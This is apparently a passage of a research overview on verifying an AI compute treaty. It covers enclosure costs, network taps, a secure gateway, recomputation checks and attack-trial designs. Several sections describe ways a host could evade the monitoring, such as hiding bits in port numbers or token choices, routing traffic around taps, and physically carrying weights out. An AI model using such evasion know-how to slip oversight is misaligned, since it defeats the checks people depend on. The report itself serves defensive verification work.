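| 20% limit | $10,000 | $720,000 | $1 billion | $202 billion |
| Estimate for sealed trays | $2,270 | $163,000 | $227 million | $46 billion |

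The estimate is above the limit for typical cases but just below the 5% limit for a regulatory requirement. It would leave only $230 per accelerator for the guarantee processor. If the nine NVLink switch trays in each rack also needed enclosures at $2,000 each, they would add $250 per accelerator and use up that remainder. A treaty would therefore probably need more than ordinary regulatory support, unless designers could reduce the running costs.

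The figure for the world fleet is probably too high for a first treaty. Many older chips cost less than $50,000 each to install, and at the H100 price of $31,250, 1% of the chips' value would be about $6.3 billion instead of $10 billion. Accelerators would also have to be located before they could be sealed, and Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had identified the facilities housing only 15% of the chips, or about 3 million. Sealing those would cost about $6.9 billion over four years.

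Inspections are cheaper per accelerator at large sites, because the sample needed to detect that a given share of devices has been altered hardly grows with the size of the fleet. Three hundred inspections a month cost about $140 per accelerator over four years in a data centre with 100,000 accelerators, but $1,440 in one with 10,000. This supports the suggestion in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) to inspect only the largest clusters, perhaps by checking randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering. The draft treaty would also reduce travel costs by having states move their chips into fewer facilities that inspectors could reach quickly.

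*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) gives rough calculations suggesting that data-centre inspections, including the disruption to business, would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The comparison assumes a treaty limited to AI development that needs very large amounts of computing, and it covers only inspections, which make up about 6% of the estimate for sealed trays. States could find the inspections affordable and still object to the cost of spares and lost performance.

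### What changes the total most

Each row below changes one assumption in the estimate for a sealed tray.

| Change | Cost per accelerator | Share of data-centre cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $2,270 | 4.5% |
| 13% of accelerators fail each year | $3,960 | 7.9% |
| Each tray enclosure costs $20,000 | $6,770 | 13.5% |
| The enclosure holds a whole rack, which leaves for 30 days after each failure | $13,450 | 27% |
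| The enclosure holds a whole rack, which returns to work after one day | $2,000 | 4% |
| False alarms destroy 0.1% of trays a year | $2,410 | 4.8% |
| False alarms destroy 1% of trays a year | $3,850 | 7.7% |
| False alarms destroy 5% of trays a year | $10,250 | 20.5% |

Enclosure size affects cost the most, but only if repairs are slow. With 3.6 failures a year in each rack, removing the rack for a month each time would require about 30 spare racks for every 100 in use. If technicians and inspectors could open and reseal the rack within a day, sealing whole racks would cost slightly less than sealing trays. It might cost even less, because a rack needs one enclosure instead of 18 and less of its traffic needs encryption. Repairs that fast would require inspectors to live near the data centre and be ready to supervise about 14 repairs a day for every 100,000 accelerators.

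The failure rate matters much less for trays than for racks. Raising it from 5% to 13% adds $1,690 to the cost of a sealed tray. If racks also have to be taken away for 30 days after each failure, the total rises to about $33,000 per accelerator, because the effects of size, failure rate and repair time multiply. Designers could therefore save more by speeding up repairs than by finding a cheaper mesh.

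In a tamper-evident system, the main cost of a false alarm is an inspection, though a false alarm might also interrupt a training run. SemiAnalysis's calculator assumes that a cluster of 5,184 GPUs has about 149 interruptions a month, which together waste 12.9% of the cluster's time. If 1% of trays had a false alarm each year, the cluster would have about one more interruption a month. If the cost of interruptions scales with their number, that would add about $50 per accelerator.

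A tamper-responsive system can destroy the accelerators. If the enclosure has *f* false alarms a year and destroys everything inside, the cost per accelerator over four years is:

cost = *f* × 4 × $40,000

The cost of false alarms per accelerator doesn't depend on how many accelerators each enclosure holds, as long as the false-alarm rate per enclosure stays the same. With larger enclosures, each false alarm means losing more accelerators, but there are fewer enclosures to raise false alarms. To keep the cost below $500 per accelerator, each enclosure would have to average less than one false alarm in 320 years.

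It may be possible to keep false alarms rare. If a fleet of 10,000 enclosures had one false alarm a year in total, the loss would be only about $16 per accelerator. But in Shaygan Tabar and colleagues' tests, a computer's fan was enough to disturb the sensors, so a real fleet could have far more false alarms than its designers expected. Nobody knows yet whether the annual false-alarm rate for an accelerator tray would be closer to 0.01% or 5%. This makes false alarms the most uncertain cost of a tamper-responsive system, though slow repairs to sealed racks could cost more.

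An average rate also doesn't show the worst case. A cooling failure or faulty update could set off thousands of alarms at once. If this destroyed every accelerator in a data centre of 100,000, the loss would be $4 billion. An attacker might also try to cause such an event. The owner would probably want insurance against it, but an insurer would have no past losses to base a price on.

### Retrofitting old accelerators or protecting new ones

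Building the enclosure into a new tray should be cheaper, because the manufacturer can design the cooling, cables and sensors together. Installing one on a tray already in use means removing it from the rack, fitting the enclosure around existing parts and testing it again. A retrofit might cost:

- $750 per accelerator for hardware, at $3,000 per tray
- $250 for labour
- $400 for damage, if technicians ruin 1% of accelerators
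- $70 for two days out of use

Retrofitting an old accelerator costs $1,470 in total, compared with $550 for hardware and installation on a new tray. The cost is also spread over fewer years of use. If the old accelerator has two years left, the retrofit costs about $735 a year, more than five times the $140 a year for a new accelerator. Running costs for spares, repairs and inspections would be similar for both.

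Retrofitting enclosures to the 3 million accelerators in facilities that Epoch AI identified would cost about $4.5 billion, while replacing those chips early would cost about $95 billion at the H100 price. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that secure on-chip verification could require replacing existing chips, possibly millions of them.

Waiting for old chips to become obsolete would avoid both expenses but, on Petrie and Aarne's timings, would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer started work on the new design. States that needed a treaty sooner would have to pay for retrofits, at least in their largest data centres, and could build protection into new trays at the same time.

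Putting a guarantee processor on the network card could make retrofits more expensive, because the largest cloud companies already use their own hardware and software to manage and encrypt their networks. Replacing these would probably be possible but costly, and the estimate doesn't include that cost.

### Who would pay

AI developers might pay for some of the protection without a treaty, because it would also make their models harder to steal. Petrie and Aarne expect companies to develop tamper resistance commercially for this reason. A developer that had already bought sealed trays would pay extra only for treaty inspections, supervised repairs and a design that rivals could trust.

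Governments could increase demand. In their 2025 overview, Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring tamper protection for some exported accelerators and for chips in high-security government projects. An exporter might accept a 4.5% cost increase to enter a market that would otherwise be closed. Early buyers would also pay much of the development cost, so the enclosures would be cheaper by the time they were needed for a treaty.

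Under a treaty, it seems reasonable for accelerator owners to pay for the enclosures, spares and lost performance, since they can reduce these costs by choosing better equipment. The parties could share the cost of inspections so that no host has a financial reason to ask for fewer. States with small AI industries might reasonably expect those with the most accelerators to pay most of the shared cost.

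Deciding who pays for false alarms is harder. If false alarms destroyed 1% of its trays each year, a data centre with 100,000 accelerators would lose $40 million worth of them. An owner who had to bear that loss would press for less sensitive sensors, which would make tampering easier. But if a shared fund replaced every destroyed accelerator with a new one, an owner could set off alarms on purpose to get rid of old hardware. The fund could remove this incentive by paying only what the accelerator was worth when it was destroyed.

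## Could verification work without sealing the accelerators?

Inspectors could leave the accelerators unsealed and monitor the cables instead. Devices would record the data entering and leaving a cluster, and the host would later have to account for it. Inspectors would choose random pieces of the record, and a separate facility would rerun the work that supposedly produced them. A secret training run would be much less useful if the host could not extract the model or send it requests without being noticed. The checking equipment would still need protection, but there would be far fewer devices to protect.

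### Tapping the cables

A data centre's external links carry users' requests, the model's answers and engineers' commands. Its internal links carry data between accelerators and to storage. A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps on the external links would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre, and optical taps on the internal links about 0.2–1.5%. The internal links are much faster and more sensitive to delay, so inspectors would probably record only random samples of their traffic.

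Optical fibre is the easiest kind of link to tap. The simplest splitter consists of two fibres whose glass cores are fused so that some of the light crosses from one to the other. It has no electronics, and both sides can examine it under a microscope. Copper cables, which are common inside racks, are harder to tap. A copper tap has to turn the electrical signal into data and transmit it again, which requires help from the makers of the switches or signal-boosting chips. Cankaya expects at least a year of work before manufacturing could start.

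The inspectors receive only a hash, which is a short cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic data, and the host keeps the data itself. If the host later changes even one character, the data will no longer match the hash.

### From a user's request to a verdict

The fullest description of such a system comes from Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It follows one request through the system:

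1. The request enters a monitored group of accelerators, and the answer leaves over the same tapped link.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting the contents.
3. A splitter sends the same hashes to the host and the inspectors. The host recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to check that the tap sent nothing else.
4. The host stores the traffic and a manifest, which lists its claims about what work each hash belongs to.
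5. Later, the inspectors choose hashes at random and send their choice to the recomputation facility over a one-way link.
6. The host supplies the matching data and the settings it used.
7. At least three separate computer systems check the data against the hashes and rerun the work. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party trusts the last.
8. The systems check whether the work followed the rules, such as whether the model was on an approved list.
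9. If they all agree, the facility releases a short verdict to both sides.

If the host can't produce the data, it fails the check. If the rerun gives a different answer or the three systems disagree, the parties investigate.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* called a mutually trusted facility for rerunning work "a tall order". Cankaya's design doesn't need any one computer that both sides trust, because a false verdict would require all three systems to fail in the same way. The fast servers that do the heavy computation don't have to be trusted either. A small trusted computer gives them the inputs but withholds the answer the host claimed, so a compromised server can't copy it.

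Interpreting a failed check is harder. A stray cosmic ray can flip a bit, and an AI system that screens answers for forbidden uses will sometimes be wrong. A commenter on the forum version, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, argued that a cheater could hide among these false alarms until inspectors learned to ignore them. This is a serious problem for rules that need judgement, such as a ban on using AI for deception, but less so for a list of approved models, where the check is exact.

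### The Secure Gateway Device

A host could also hide a message in traffic that looks normal. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway to prevent this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the design, which nobody has yet demonstrated in hardware. Outgoing traffic passes through several stages:

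1. A processor overwrites the parts of each packet that a sender can choose freely, such as port numbers. By choosing between two port numbers, a sender could hide one bit in each connection. At 1,000 connections a second, that adds up to about 10 megabytes a day.
2. The gateway holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, which removes most messages hidden in their timing.
3. A processor that the inspectors trust hashes the contents and sends out the hashes.
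4. The host's own device changes the timing of the hashes, so the inspectors' processor can't use it to leak the host's secrets. Splitters let the host check the hashes and let the inspectors' processor check that the host passed them on unchanged.

The replacement port numbers have to be random, so the two sides generate them together, using the same kind of commitment they use to pick devices to inspect. Each side's device supplies a string of bits, and the gateway combines the strings by writing a 1 wherever they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. Both sides can then watch the outgoing traffic to confirm that the gateway used the right numbers.

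The gateway also has to prevent inspectors from working out the host's data by guessing. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a typical model has about 200,000 different tokens. If each hash covered a single token in a predictable format, inspectors could hash all 200,000 possibilities and find the one that matched. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens at a time or hashing many packets together.

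The largest remaining leak is through the model's answers. If the recomputation facility tolerates small differences, the host can choose between tokens with almost equal probabilities and encode a message in its choices. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second. At that rate, leaking the 810-gigabyte Llama 3 model would take about two days.

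### Getting exactly the same answer

To close this leak, the facility has to reproduce the host's answers exactly. This is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

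*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), also by Cankaya, concludes that modern inference software gives repeatable results if the facility knows the key settings, including the type of accelerator, the exact model, the software versions, how the host divided the work between accelerators, and how many requests it processed together. Only the last of these changes during normal operation, and the host can record it as a single number. The result is encouraging, but the demonstration used a small model with 4 billion parameters.

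Training is harder to verify than inference. The commenter who raised the problem of false alarms also argued that every part of the software would have to be repeatable, including code that its suppliers keep secret. After Cankaya replied, the commenter dropped this objection for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until training checks are ready. This would leave a large gap in verifying a treaty whose main purpose is to limit training.

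The parties could partly fill this gap by restricting most clusters to inference. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which limits on bandwidth between accelerators affected training and inference differently. A limit that severely slows training but allows inference would be simpler than recording everything, though inspectors would still have to make sure the host didn't add faster cables.

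Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the recomputation facility. They let the host show, without revealing a model's weights, that the model produced a particular answer. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on a single GPU to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the recorded requests broke the rules. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs handling similar requests, 0.028% is the work of about 56 GPUs.

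### Work that never leaves the building

These checks start from recorded traffic, so they can miss a computation that sends nothing out. A host could secretly train a model inside the cluster, keep it there and use it for short answers. Cankaya considers it realistic to limit hidden communication to less than a few kilobits a second, but not to eliminate it. At one kilobit a second, sending out the 810-gigabyte model would take about 205 years, but sending a 3,000-character answer would take 24 seconds.

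Inspectors therefore also need to account for the cluster's computing capacity. If they can account for 90% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s, the other 10% equals 10,000 accelerators, roughly enough to secretly complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 54 days. The accounting would have to be quite precise, and Cankaya's draft defers the method to other researchers' work, which is not yet published.

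Power meters are of limited help. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), inspectors could rerun the declared work to measure how much energy it needs, but their hardware would not match the host's exactly. The host would also choose the number format and data for any hidden work, and both affect how much computation it gets from the remaining energy.

Another option is to fill the accelerators' memory with random data and then request random pieces of it. If the host can return them quickly enough, it has little room left for a hidden model. Filling the main memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and filling their drives takes hours. A server can read its own memory in about 0.1 to 0.2 microseconds but needs one or two microseconds to fetch data from another server, so a slow response could reveal that the data was stored elsewhere. However, Cankaya knows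 of no demonstration that a network probe can detect this difference.

A guarantee processor inside a sealed enclosure would have an advantage here, because it could measure the accelerator's work directly.

### What still needs protection

| Part | What an attacker could do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Taps and gateway | Replace them or forge hashes | Tamper-evident enclosures, cameras and random inspections |
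| Cables | Send traffic around the tap | Continuous monitoring of the cabling |
| Recomputation servers | Leak the host's data or fake a verdict | Isolation from other networks, cross-checks and strict guarding |
| Building | Send data by radio or power line, or carry it out | Sensors, jamming, filters and monitoring of everyone who enters |

The building is the hardest part to protect. A 28-terabyte hard drive could hold more than 30 copies of the Llama 3 model, so one unsearched technician carrying such a drive could defeat the gateway. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes cheap enclosures, sensors, jamming and unannounced inspections to counter hidden links, and estimates that the materials would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price.

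The recomputation servers need even stricter protection, because they handle the host's most valuable data and include computers that the inspectors control. Even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious computer could leak one bit just by causing a fault, so the parties would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. But the whole facility might fit in three racks, which would make heavy guarding practical.

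The network approach therefore shrinks the area that needs tamper protection and moves it away from the accelerators. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators would need about 250 gateways if there were one per 400 accelerators, compared with 25,000 enclosures for trays of four. A gateway should also give off far less heat than an accelerator tray, so designers could borrow more from the enclosures that banks already use.

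Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite, but doubts that anyone will soon be able to guarantee tamper protection against a highly capable state. The overview therefore includes seals and PUFs as useful layers without relying on them alone. It also lists as an open research problem how to make tamper-evident enclosures that are cheap to mass-produce and retrofit, so progress on enclosures would help both approaches.

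### Sealed or unsealed?

| | Sealed accelerators | Unsealed accelerators with network checks |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of secrets | Details stay in the enclosure, which also makes models harder to steal | Data stays on site but enters a facility with the inspectors' computers |
| Retrofit | Possible, but complicates cooling and repair | Easier for fibre links, harder for copper |
| Dependence on the chip maker | Probably high, especially for control of link encryption | Low for fibre, higher for copper |
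| Ability to stop future misuse | Possible with a guarantee processor and a reliable tamper response | Very limited once the host removes the equipment |
| Exposure to hidden links | Lower while enclosures and encryption remain intact | High if a link bypasses the gateway |
| Exposure to undeclared chips | They can't join a sealed cluster but can work alone | They can work inside the building if inspectors miss them, or elsewhere |

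The best argument for network checks is that they might be ready sooner. Cankaya wants a system that the parties could deploy in weeks or months using parts already on the market, though nobody has shown that this is achievable. By comparison, Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years just to add protection to new accelerator designs. Technicians could also keep repairing servers normally, as long as someone checked what they carried in and out.

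Network checks also require less trust in chips. Cankaya recommends that researchers put much less effort into developing processors that rival states can both trust, because nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with very simple devices. A flexHEG could reduce this problem by using processors from several makers, but it would still have to protect them inside the host's accelerators.

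By published estimates, network checks could also cost less than the $2,270 per accelerator for sealed trays. In a data centre costing $50,000 per accelerator, internal taps would cost $100 to $750 per accelerator, and materials for blocking hidden links up to $500. Storing a year of traffic would add about €225 on Cankaya and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic assumptions. The network figures exclude the costs of guards, recomputation and accounting for hidden work.

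The case for sealing accelerators is stronger if the treaty's limits must hold after inspectors leave. A host that expelled the inspectors could disconnect the gateways and use every accelerator freely. Tamper-responsive enclosures, combined with licences that need regular renewal, could make the accelerators stop working, but nobody has publicly shown that such an enclosure can resist a state attacking it openly. Tamper-evident enclosures would have no advantage over network checks in this case.

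Network checks and sealed gateways seem a sensible starting point for a first treaty that only verifies past use. The parties could add sealed accelerators where they need direct measurements or protection against theft.

Neither approach finds undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, if nobody tries to hide them. They can't rule out that a host could deliberately conceal a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger size would be difficult to hide. At full speed, 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six days. To find such a site, the parties would need to track chips from the factory and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

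## How close is a working enclosure, and what would show that it is ready?

Companies and researchers are building prototypes of tamper-resistant AI hardware, but there is no public evidence that anyone has run a sealed accelerator tray at full load for months and then let independent attackers try to open it. A tamper-evident enclosure could plausibly reach that point within a few years. A tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand attack by a state is further away, and Petrie and Aarne leave it out of their development plan.

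### The forecasts so far

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* forecast in August 2024 that "a consolidated R&D effort" could demonstrate compelling prototypes by the end of 2025. It graded each part of the design on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in use). The parts started between levels 2 and 6, and the goal was for all of them to reach at least level 7, a prototype working in its real environment. For an enclosure, that would be a sealed tray running in a data centre.

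They very probably missed that target, but the consolidated effort didn't happen either. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, Cankaya writes that people in AI verification had not been meeting to agree on the next steps and who would take them. Missing the target is therefore weak evidence about how hard the engineering is.

Later forecasts were also conditional. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack and colleagues (2025) thought states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Petrie and Aarne gave separate estimates for different parts of the work.

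| Goal | Forecast | Condition or starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Compelling flexHEG prototypes | By the end of 2025 | A consolidated research effort |
| Tamper-evident methods adapted to accelerators | 2–10 person-years, usable in 1–3 years | A team starts work |
| Full flexHEG system | A $10–100 million project | Someone funds it |
| Chips with built-in protection displace older ones at the frontier | 3.7–7.9 years | A manufacturer starts work |
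| Verification of data-centre rules | A few years | Serious effort by states |

If a team had started adapting tamper-evident methods when Petrie and Aarne published their report in April 2025, the results would become usable between April 2026 and April 2028. It is too early to call that forecast wrong. The work also looks cheap. It would cost $400,000 to $2 million, assuming $200,000 per person-year and excluding long trials.

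### Where the 3.7 to 7.9 years come from

The range for built-in protection is the sum of two delays. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing the leading accelerator designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the older chips to stop being useful at the frontier, based on an analysis by Epoch AI.

The design time is the less well-supported number. Nvidia doesn't publish its schedules, but Petrie and Aarne mention sources that estimate major changes take three years from design to rollout. If the design takes three years, the total would be 5.7 to 6.9 years.

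Old chips become less important as the world adds new ones. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power doubles every year and every new chip has the protection. After three years, the old chips provide an eighth of the total. If doubling takes two years, they still provide about 35%. Petrie and Aarne accept that slower growth would lengthen their estimate, and doubt that the current trend can continue past 2030, because AI would start to need a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

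If a manufacturer started work in January 2027, protected chips would replace unprotected ones between about September 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG deployed at scale by 2027, in time for the huge data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. By their figures, a treaty that had to cover most frontier accelerators this decade would need retrofits.

### Who is building enclosures

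TamperSec, a start-up that develops enclosures for AI hardware, appears to be the company working most directly on the problem. It claims in a recruitment notice that its product "prevents nanometer modifications at AI chips" and so stops attackers from stealing model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. This probably means that the enclosure keeps an attacker's tools away from the chip's tiny circuits, not that it detects holes a nanometre wide, which would take a sensor about 300,000 times as sensitive as the mesh Immler and colleagues designed.

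The notice gives no measurements to support the claim. It advertises jobs for an engineer to design the sensor layers, conductive traces and shielding, and for someone to find early customers and arrange pilot programmes. TamperSec was evidently still developing the product when the notice appeared.

In their paper on fingerprinting cluster traffic, Cankaya and colleagues cite "Happel (2026)" for tamper-proof accelerator enclosures. Jonathan Happel founded TamperSec, and the reference leads to the company's website, so the citation is not independent evidence that the enclosure works.

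At least one team says it has demonstrated prototypes in public, at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere. Its project, listed in a directory run by PL Network, aims to design open, tamper-proof computing hardware that could disable itself if someone broke a rule. A demonstration can show that a sensor responds to a screwdriver, but not how well it would work against a specialist with a laboratory and a year to prepare. The GPU-destroying detonator in the BSides Las Vegas talk had no tamper sensor yet.

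Most of the known money has come from private donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists $4.1 million in recommended grants from Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson:

- $1,342,000 to Earendil, for one project on security layers and another on standards
- $1,229,000 to Amodo Design
- $1,016,000 to four American universities
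- $461,000 to TamperSec
- $51,000 to the Mila research institute and the Center for AI Safety

The fund warned that some grants might not go ahead. Even if all did, the total would be less than half the lowest price Petrie and Aarne gave for a full system. TamperSec's share would pay for about 2.3 person-years at $200,000 each, just inside the range they gave for adapting tamper-evident methods.

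Governments have done less in public. ARIA paid for the 2025 flexHEG reports, and there may be classified American work. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, the head of Amodo urges the British government to join existing verification projects through its AI Security Institute before starting its own.

### Amodo's assessment and Lucid's testbed

Amodo is a British hardware engineering company. Its *AI Verification* recruitment page describes work on proofs of concept and on prototypes of full verification systems. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the company says it is building a pilot system for recomputation.

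Amodo also publishes the Verification SitRep, a status report on the field. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* summarises the SitRep's grades for recomputation, the main alternative to sealed accelerators. Recomputation algorithms have made significant progress, but attack trials have not started. The SitRep grades physical security and audits as "not on track", along with the security of the recomputation servers and the methods for making sure that network taps are installed properly. These grades don't measure progress on accelerator enclosures, but they show that physical security is holding back recomputation too.

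Lucid, which develops verification hardware, plans to spend 18 months on a testbed inside a government-funded research institute. It will retrofit two servers, each with eight H100s, and leave them running the institute's real workloads. The equipment is supposed to verify where the computing happens, what kind of work the servers do, and which model they have loaded.

The institute will control the attack trials, and Lucid won't see the test plan in advance. The attackers will try to replace the chips that store firmware, use the hardware's debugging ports, fake power readings and physically tamper with the equipment. Both sides will agree on publication rules before the tests begin, and they will publish failures too. This arrangement avoids the main weaknesses of payment-terminal certification.

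However, the testbed won't show whether enclosures work. Lucid's targets include estimating computation from power use to within 10%, detecting when someone moves the GPUs, and fixing every serious software flaw the attackers find. Lucid has no target for how long the hardware should resist a physical attack. It says the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to 100,000 accelerators.

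### What an enclosure should have to pass

No agreed standard appears to exist for deciding when an accelerator enclosure is ready for a treaty. The tests in the table are a proposal based on requirements in the sources, and their numbers are illustrative. Petrie and Aarne's design goals include compatibility with cooling systems, rare false alarms, little effect on reliability, resistance to invasive attacks and a way for third parties to check for backdoors. Lucid's plan adds tests with independent attackers and real workloads.

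| Test | Tamper-evident enclosure | Tamper-responsive enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Heat | A tray runs at its full 4.8 kW without slowing down | The same, and a cooling failure doesn't set off the response |
| Operation | 300 tray-years in working data centres | 960 tray-years, with the destructive part disconnected |
| False alarms | Fewer than 1 per 100 trays a year | Fewer than 1 per 320 trays a year |
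| Repairs | Inspectors recognise trays that attackers opened before the repair | The same, and technicians can disarm and rearm the device safely |
| Attack | Attackers try to open and reclose trays without leaving signs | Attackers try to keep the accelerators working, and needn't hide anything |
| Loss of power | Signs of tampering survive until an inspection | The response still works after the longest permitted storage |
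| Examination | Every party studies the design and takes apart random samples | The same, and every party is satisfied that nobody can trigger the response remotely |

The operating times come from the false-alarm limits. If a trial lasts *T* tray-years and has no false alarms, testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*T* per tray per year. Showing that fewer than 1% of trays have a false alarm each year therefore takes 300 tray-years, such as 600 trays for six months. If Lucid's two servers had enclosures and went 18 months without a false alarm, that would show only that the rate was below about one per server per year.

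The stricter limit for a tamper-responsive enclosure keeps down the cost of destroyed hardware, and showing that an enclosure meets it takes 960 tray-years of testing. The testers could disconnect the capacitor or explosive and record each time it would have gone off, so the accelerators could keep doing useful work during the trial. At $2,000 per enclosure, equipping 960 trays for a one-year trial would cost about $1.9 million.

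This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. But a failed pump or faulty update could set off false alarms in every tray in a building at once, so the trial should cover several sites. The testers should also cause such events on purpose, by switching off pumps, cutting the power and shaking trays as a lorry would.

Three hundred tray-years should also produce about 60 accelerator failures at a rate of 5% a year, which is enough to practise supervised repair. Attackers could secretly open some of the failed trays first. If the inspectors then identified all of 29 opened trays, they could be 95% confident of recognising more than 90% of trays opened by that method. If they identified all of only five, they could be equally confident of recognising only more than about 50%. The inspectors would also have to examine untouched trays, or they could pass by calling every tray suspicious.

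### Paying people to break it

An attack trial needs a stated budget, because a failed attack is weak evidence of security if the attackers had too little money for a serious attempt. RAND's $10 million limit for a leading state agency's standard operation would be a reasonable starting point for the tamper-evident enclosure. This equals the low estimate for developing the whole flexHEG system, so testing may cost as much as development.

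The attackers should have the full design and plenty of trays to practise on, and should measure how much it costs to open each further tray without detection. At the $40,000 assumed earlier for an unsealed accelerator, four cost $160,000. The enclosure is strong enough once opening another tray of four undetected costs more than that, because unsealed accelerators are then cheaper.

No trial could reproduce an attack at RAND's top level, where a state spends up to $1 billion. The parties would have to extrapolate from smaller attacks, and they could easily be wrong. They should therefore repeat the trials throughout the life of the design.

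A tamper-responsive enclosure needs a harder trial because an overt attacker can accept losing some of the accelerators. If the response failed on 10% of trays in a fleet of 100,000 accelerators, the state would keep 10,000 working ones, nearly enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 54 days. The response would have to work on 299 trays in a row to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than 1% of the time. Those tests would destroy about $48 million worth of hardware if the trays held new accelerators, but most of the tests could use obsolete ones. The enclosure should fail the trial if even one accelerator survives and the attackers can explain and repeat what they did.

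The trial also has to cover unplugged trays. The 2024 memo suggests keeping the power on during shipping, as refrigerated lorries do. Another suggestion is a circuit that holds back the destructive charge only while it has power. An attacker would then gain nothing by waiting for the battery to die, but an honest owner who forgot about a spare tray would lose it.

A state that examines the enclosure and finds a weakness may prefer to keep it secret for later use. Its approval therefore can't reassure the other parties, so each party needs its own specialists to examine the enclosure. Independent attackers should also earn more for a successful attack than for reporting that they found no weakness.

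### Which agreements each milestone would support

A tamper-evident enclosure that passed these tests could support a treaty that verifies past use, such as a limit on the size of training runs, once a trustworthy guarantee processor also exists. It would be a poor basis for a ban on copying a particular model or for any rule that a few weeks of open cheating could defeat.

Enclosures for network gateways and recomputation servers could be ready sooner and would support network checks on unsealed data centres. They could also provide the first long record of how enclosures perform in a rival's building, before anyone seals thousands of accelerators.

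A treaty that limits how chips are used in the future needs an enclosure that has reached the tamper-responsive milestone. The same enclosure could support exports that require the buyer to follow certain rules, if the buyer will accept a chip that can destroy itself.

### Cameras, seals and guards in the meantime

If states wanted an agreement before either milestone was reached, they could start with ordinary physical security. Inspectors would seal the racks or server cases, cameras would monitor them, and guards from both sides would control who and what entered the building. Designs for network checks already rely on such measures, though Cankaya and colleagues leave the details to others.

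These measures can be effective against large violations. Suppose 250 cameras watch 25,000 trays for 30 days, and technicians spend ten minutes tampering with each of 4,000 trays. Tampering would then appear in about 0.37% of the footage. Inspectors could watch 1,000 randomly chosen one-minute clips in less than 17 hours, and would have about a 98% chance of seeing some of the tampering, assuming they recognised it.

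Tampering would be difficult to recognise on camera because technicians would be replacing about 14 failed accelerators a day, and removing a tray to tamper with it would look much like removing one for repair. The host could also tamper with a tray somewhere without cameras, so inspectors would need to log every tray that left the cameras' view and examine it before it returned. A sealed transport case and a guard could protect the tray in transit.

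The cameras and seals need protection too. Inspectors should keep the signing keys for the footage inside tamper-responsive housings and replace seals often enough to limit the time a host has to copy them. Amodo recommends combining technical verification with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits, so that a host who fools one still risks discovery by another.

Like network checks, interim security works only while inspectors can stay. It also can't detect changes made to the chips before monitoring began. If technicians had already altered an accelerator, sealing it later would preserve the alteration. Inspectors should therefore take apart a random sample of accelerators before any retrofit and watch the rest until the enclosures are closed.
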